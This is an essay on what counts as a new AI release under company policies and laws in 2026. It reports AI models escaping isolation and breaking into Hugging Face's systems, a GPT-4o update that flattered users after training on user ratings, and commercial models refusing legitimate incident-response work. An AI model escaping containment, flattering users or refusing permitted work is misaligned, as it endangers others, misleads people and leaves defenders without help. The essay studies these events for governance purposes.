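The defence of Altman's silence about ChatGPT depended on the premise that a release is significant only if the model is new. Fable 5 is a good test of that premise because Anthropic says what stayed the same.

Suppose Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June and opened Fable 5 to the public a month later. The model would no longer have been new, so on this premise the public launch would have needed no notice or review. Yet Anthropic had postponed public access in April because it lacked good enough safeguards. Similarly, if Anthropic switched off Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, the weights would stay the same, but anyone could use hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders.

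The premise holds if we count a model and its safeguards as one product, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are then different models, as their names suggest. But by that definition ChatGPT was a new model too, so the defence of Altman still fails.

The restrictions on Mythos 5 also show that the audience can matter even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. Anthropic let its partners use the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, but did not let the public use it that way. GPT-3.5 was much less dangerous, so opening it to a wider audience in 2022 carried less risk. A company can reasonably decide that a weak model needs only a brief review before it opens to everyone, but the fact that developers already have the model isn't enough to justify that decision.

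Anthropic released Fable 5 to developers and chat users on the same day, with the same safeguards for both groups. Developers had full access from the start, but Anthropic limited subscribers' access because it expected more demand than it could serve. Subscribers' plans included Fable 5 until 22 June, after which Anthropic intended to charge for it separately until it had more capacity. So by 2026 a company could launch a frontier model without the long gap between API and chat release that made ChatGPT so hard to classify.

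### Who has to wait

Safeguards and restrictions also hold up people with good reasons to use a model, including victims investigating an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 case at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an autonomous agent broke into the company's systems, its staff wanted AI help in reconstructing the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

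Commey's model compares three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some have little money. Casual misusers will use a dangerous tool if it is easy to get but won't work hard to find one.

If a developer withholds its model, each group has to wait for a substitute. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant yearly rate λ, so its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model gives the group access immediately, which adds e^(−λt) to its expected capability after t years, where 1 is full use of the model. The table uses Commey's example rates and assumes the model is equally useful to every group.

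| Group | Yearly rate | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61 percent | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50 percent | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 |

At these rates, withholding the model hurts defenders more than skilled attackers, because the attackers are better at finding substitutes. This is a serious objection to justifying secrecy by pointing to hostile governments. But publishing the model helps casual misusers most, so whether to publish depends on what each group does with the access it gains.

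Suppose a full unit of capability lets defenders prevent 4 units of harm, skilled attackers cause 3 and casual misusers cause 1. Release then prevents about 2 units of harm and causes about 2.2, so it does slightly more harm than good. If casual misusers cause only half as much harm, release causes about 1.7 units in total and becomes worthwhile. The developer would also have to weigh the disadvantage of being unable to take the model back.

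The rate for casual misusers may be too low. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Some casual misusers would find those models. If casual misusers had to wait two years on average, release would add 0.61 for them instead of nearly 1. Commey warns that the gap between release dates differs from the time a group needs to get a model working. He also chose his rates for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

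Project Glasswing resembles another policy in the paper, which gives selected defenders a head start before a public release. The head start protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy their repairs at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

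μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's example, defenders take about five months on average to deploy a repair (μ = 2.5), and attackers again have a rate of 0.95. A one-year window succeeds 70 percent of the time, and a nine-week window, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, succeeds about 33 percent of the time. A longer window helps little if defenders are slow. If they take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would do hardly any better.

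The nine-week figure makes Anthropic's policy look worse than it was, because the formula assumes that attackers get the full model when the window closes. Fable 5 still had its cybersecurity safeguards in June, so defenders kept part of their advantage. The formula also covers only a single typical repair, but attackers can choose the weakest target. A hospital that was not a partner, or had not installed the repair, could remain exposed however well the partners did.

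Commey also compared four complete policies: keeping control, a head start followed by publication, publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. He tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the head start in 31.3 percent, keeping control in 18.3 percent and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions tested and are not probabilities that each policy is right. Keeping control came out best 7.7 percent of the time when Commey narrowed the range and 32.3 percent when he widened it.

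The model leaves out some things that could change the answer. It treats each group's search as independent, which excludes a leak that gives everyone the language model at once. It assumes a substitute is either adequate or useless, and it leaves out the chance that a selected defender will pass the language model on. It also puts all hosted access into one category, so a preview for a few security teams and a free public chat page both count as keeping control. In the main example, misuse under that policy is only 4 percent of what it would be if the developer published the weights with few safeguards. That figure might be reasonable for the preview, but it is probably too low for the public chat page. A company deciding whether to add a chat page would need a separate estimate for casual misusers, who would get access immediately but could not remove the safeguards as easily as from a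 downloaded copy.

Commey also distinguishes society's interests from the developer's. A company that sells access may keep a model restricted for longer than safety requires. A company that profits when others build on its model may publish too early, because most of the resulting harm falls on others. His point applies to Anthropic's restrictions in 2026 and to the open model that Altman proposed in 2022.

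### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used another order for its Kimi K3 model. It opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Commey compares this gap with the 264 days between GPT-2's announcement and the release of its largest version. Commey also compares it with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers published the weights on the day they announced the models.

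Hosting the full model first gave Moonshot better evidence about public use than OpenAI got by publishing small versions of GPT-2. But in only eleven days, Moonshot could have found technical faults and obvious gaps in its safeguards, with little chance to detect patient attackers or harms that build up over months of use. This was a staged release in the full sense only if something Moonshot learned could have stopped it from publishing the weights.

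Few people could run Kimi K3 on their own computers, even after its weights were published. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. At the early-2025 price of about $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $1.6 million. A well-funded company or government could run the model privately from 27 July and remove its safeguards. Most other people had been able to use it through Moonshot's service since 16 July, and would benefit from the published weights only if another company hosted the model, perhaps more cheaply or with fewer restrictions.

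## What laws and company policies count as a new release

Whether a company must provide notice, testing or review at a step like Kimi K3's move from hosted service to download depends on which event triggers the relevant rule. Some rules apply when a company introduces a new model, others apply when a person starts talking to an AI system, and one American order in 2026 depended on the user's nationality. A company that adds a chat window to an existing model may therefore have new duties under one law and none under another.

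### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Roughly, a model is the trained program and a system is the product built around it. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, states that a model is an essential part of a system but needs "further components, such as for example a user interface" to become one. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on models, applies the same test in its guidance on AI agents. It expects agents to count as systems because they will usually have some form of interface.

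By this test, text-davinci-002 was a model and ChatGPT was a system. Duties on models begin at a different time from duties on systems, so not every chat interface is a new release.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model, such as documenting it, begin when the developer places it on the EU market. The Act defines this as making the model available there for the first time, and a recital lists APIs and downloads among the ways to do it. A company that began selling a model through an API in spring doesn't place it on the market again by opening a chat page in autumn. If the chat page comes first, as it did for ChatGPT's model, the page counts, because a developer that builds its model into its own product also places the model on the market. A free research preview would count too, since the Act's definition covers products supplied without charge.

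The chat-tuned version could still be a new model, because developers can fine-tune models "into new models" under the recital. The Commission took a narrower view in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat anything the same developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as further work on the same model. A different company that modifies the model counts as the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did. OpenAI's tuning of InstructGPT used less than 2 percent. On this reading, chat tuning of that kind would almost never create a new model. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could read the recital more literally.

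The Act adds duties for the largest models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. This notice can be due during training, months before anyone outside the company uses the model. Large developers have also signed a code of practice under which they file safety reports. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet that code. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes its capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A chat interface could be such an integration, but OpenAI would first have to conclude that it made the model riskier.

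Article 50 imposes the duty that most clearly follows from offering a chat interface. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose systems talk to people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. An explanatory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* cites the risk of impersonation or deceit as the reason. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Commission issued its guidelines on the duty on 20 July, two weeks before it took effect. The duty is light enough that ChatGPT, which routinely told people it was a language model, would have met it in 2022.

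The two sets of rules can also apply at different times. The European Commission (2025) gives companies until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A company that opens a chat page in late 2026 for a model it has sold since 2024 can therefore wait until August 2027 to document the model, but has to label the chatbot on the day the page opens.

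### What "deploy" means in California

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying such a model as letting a third party use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. This covers API access, a chat page and published weights. It excludes access that a company gives outsiders mainly to help develop or evaluate the model.

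SB 53's main duty is that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Opening a chat page for an unchanged model is therefore a deployment that requires no report. This is close to the second premise in the defence of Altman, that a release is significant only if the model is new, except that SB 53 also covers substantial modifications.

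The report must give the model's release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is sufficient. A company may publish the report at launch, which gives the public no time to respond beforehand.

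SB 53 doesn't define how much modification is substantial. It requires each large developer to publish a framework on its website explaining how it decides. Companies therefore set their own test, which OpenAI's directors did not have in 2022. They have an obvious reason to make the test lenient, but it still limits them because SB 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks and provides for civil penalties.

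A generous exemption for modified models would also depend on the earlier report still describing the later version, which readers can't count on. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked how fully developers documented the original training of 41 open models or groups of models. When they compared releases with the previous one in the same family, disclosure had fallen in 11 of 24 comparisons and risen in six. They counted earlier documents only if the developer had said that the details still applied, and often it had not. Their audit covers new base models, so it is only indirect evidence about retuned chatbots, but readers would have the same problem if developers didn't say which earlier details still applied to those.

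SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses for later tuning as well as for the original training run. If a base model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations and chat tuning takes another 0.2 × 10^25, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. That is above the law's threshold of 10^26, so the tuned version is a frontier model even though the base model was not. ChatGPT's original model, GPT-3.5, was probably far below the threshold. GPT-3's original training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-3.5 would have needed more than 300 times as many to reach 10^26.

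A company that opened a research preview like ChatGPT today might claim the exemption for evaluation, arguing that the preview exists mainly to evaluate the model and so is not a deployment. That argument looks weak for a page that anyone can visit, since most visitors come to get something done. It is stronger for giving fifty security testers access for a month, which is presumably the kind of case the legislature had in mind. Project Glasswing was closer to use than to evaluation, because its partners were repairing their own software.

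### A law that depends on conversation

SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, took effect on the same day as SB 53, but it has no computing threshold and applies whether or not the model is new. It covers systems that people talk to in ordinary language, that give human-like answers, and that can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, as well as video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm.

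Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to the public must tell users that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator may not let the bot talk to users without a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be children that the bot isn't human and that they should take a break.

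These are close to the dangers OpenAI listed when it discouraged developers from building friendship bots on GPT-3. The exception for games also addresses the concern of the developer who thought those rules were too strict for game characters. Under SB 243, Rohrer, who ran Project December, would have needed a suicide-prevention protocol before opening the site, even though GPT-3 was already available to developers. OpenAI, which supplied the model, would not have had this duty.

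Under SB 243, adding conversation to an old model can be significant, but it is unclear whether this applies to general assistants. ChatGPT was built to answer questions and draft text, and a company could call it a productivity tool, which the law partly excludes. But people also confide in it, and the law's definition depends on what a system can do as well as what its maker intended. A chatbot with memory of earlier conversations is more likely to be covered than the ChatGPT of 2022, which had none.

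### Washington's role in 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that the order had created the basic structure of a workable system but had failed to make it mandatory. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

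Events soon strengthened Heath's complaint. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it would have to disable the models for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

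The directive worked as a recall, since both models were already in use. Its concern was who could reach the model, and it treated Fable 5, the public version with all its safeguards, the same as the restricted Mythos 5. A company with forty vetted users can quickly check their nationalities, but a company with a public chat page can't quickly find out which of its visitors are foreign. An export rule like this one is therefore hardest to comply with when a company launches a public chat interface, the kind of launch that OpenAI's defenders regarded as minor.

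Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, written the day after the directive, took it as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation. The need for stability is hard to dispute. The government had asked for voluntary access before release, then within days forced a released product off the market. Even a company that had fully complied with the June order could not have learned from it that this might happen.

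OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether a model cleared for selected customers would need clearance again before being released to everyone. A staged release gives the government several chances to intervene, and a developer planning one would want to know which steps count as a new release.

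### Three disputes over the word "release"

Companies make promises of their own, and several disputes have turned on how those promises were worded.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. The next day, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". GPT-4.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o at writing code, but releasing it without a card was consistent with that promise because OpenAI also decided which models counted as "frontier". SB 53 now defines the term by whether the computing used in training exceeds a threshold, so a model above the threshold is covered even if the company has a better one.

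A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, another case of putting a chat interface on a model that developers already had. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the model brought no new ways of interacting and was not more intelligent than OpenAI's o3. He said its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it would have been in 2022, because ChatGPT's users already had a chat window and several models of similar strength, so adding another changed little. Heidecke's reasoning also implies that a release would be more significant if it introduced a new way of interacting, as ChatGPT did for the general public in November 2022.

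Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it launched as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. Within days it had opened the model to users of its free app without publishing a model card, a document similar to a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product side of Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered this an experimental release, had tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April.

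In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Both the tests and the delay seem to have been real. A company can reasonably try out a model before finishing the paperwork, but it should then limit the trial. The label "experimental" described Google's confidence in the product, not how many people could use it. Neither the EU's definition of placing a model on the market nor California's definition of deployment makes an exception for models with that label.

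The third dispute came up in the Musk trial. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review potentially risky models before users got them. Toner testified, Local News Matters reports, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. She also said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version, in November 2023 without a review, and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one.

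Microsoft had already responded to the first charge in 2024. It initially denied to the New York Times that it had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, then confirmed that its search engine Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the joint safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft called these trials "flights", a common term for testing a feature on a fraction of users. They were still a release to the people who saw the results. The small audience may have made it a minor one, but the board existed to make that judgement.

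Altman's answer about GPT-4 Turbo is harder to assess. GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than GPT-4 and could read much longer documents, so someone could honestly consider it a revision of a model the joint board had already seen. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati that the company's lawyers had said no review was necessary, and that OpenAI's top lawyer told her he had not said so. If that account is right, the exemption did not come from any rule, and the chief executive could waive a review by describing a model as an update. Toner said the joint board's procedures had become "less slapdash" during her time as a director, but she still worried about its "fragility".

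### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The model's name and the chat window stayed the same, and OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Within days users were posting screenshots of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and applauding a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

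OpenAI published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong. It had combined several changes that looked helpful on their own. One was an extra reward, during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it launched the update because the automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good.

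A rule that applied only to new models, new interfaces or wider access would have missed this retuning, which involved none of them. It mattered because hundreds of millions of people were already talking to the chatbot, some about their health and relationships. Developers using a fixed version of GPT-4o through the API did not get the change. A chat launch can therefore make later tuning more significant than it would have been for a model that only programmers used.

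OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a launch over behaviour problems such as unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the test scores were good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, and concluded that no launch should count as small. That conclusion goes rather far, since OpenAI changes ChatGPT constantly and could not review a corrected spelling in the system instructions as thoroughly as it would review GPT-5. Still, a check for flattery would have taken little effort, and the company had written about the problem before.

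### Reviews before anyone outside has access

By late 2026 OpenAI had moved some of its checks to well before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the stages in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

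During research the model stays in isolated environments, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust its training to prevent harm. Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model for ordinary work, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. They also replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave.

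External deployment brings more users, including some who want to use the model for harm. At this stage, OpenAI does further safety tests, runs automated attacks on the model and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews warnings from its monitoring of employees' use of the model. OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient.

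An incident in July 2026 prompted this early start. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, so no rule tied to public release would have applied to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. SB 53 partly addresses this risk by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

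OpenAI proposed an even earlier trigger, during training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Much of the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot is reinforcement learning.

The new stages also give directors a defined role. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. This is an improvement on directors learning about a launch from Twitter, but it doesn't guarantee that they will hear about every launch in advance.

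The scheme would not have counted the launch of ChatGPT as a new release stage. An API and a public chat page are both external deployment, which is the last stage, so adding a chat page to a model that OpenAI already sells to developers would not move it into a new stage. OpenAI might well review such a launch anyway, but the three stages alone would not require it to.

### Four changes under each rule

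Suppose Alder, the invented company, operates in both the EU and California, has copied OpenAI's stages, and now has enough revenue and a large enough model for all these rules to apply. It sells a new model through an API, then puts the same model on a free chat page. Later it retunes the chatbot to sound warmer. Finally, it switches off the cybersecurity filters for everyone without changing the weights. The table applies the rules as they stood in December 2026.

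| Rule | New model on an API | Chat page, same model | Warmer personality | Same model, fewer filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on models | Yes | No new duty, unless the page raises the risk | Same model, but Alder may have to revise its safety report | Same model, but Alder may have to revise its safety report |
| EU duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine | Falls on customers who build chatbots | Yes | Continues | Continues |
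| SB 53 transparency report | Yes | No | Only if Alder's framework treats the change as substantial | Unclear |
| SB 243 on companion chatbots | Falls on customers who offer companions | Yes, if the chatbot can act as a companion | Yes, if the update makes it a companion | No change |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary early access, if the framework covers the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
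| US export controls | Government can restrict access | Government can restrict access | Government can restrict access | Government can restrict access |
| OpenAI's three stages | Review before external deployment | No new stage | No new stage, but OpenAI's 2025 promise calls for behaviour checks | No new stage |

The entry for SB 53 is uncertain because the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough that a lawyer could include the filters. Removing them might then be a substantial modification. If "model" means only the weights, Alder does not have to publish a new report. Even then, SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and Alder could violate that rule if its website kept describing the old filters.

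Reducing the filters could be the most dangerous of the four changes, as Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 suggest. Yet none of the rules in the table clearly requires Alder to publish a new safety report first.
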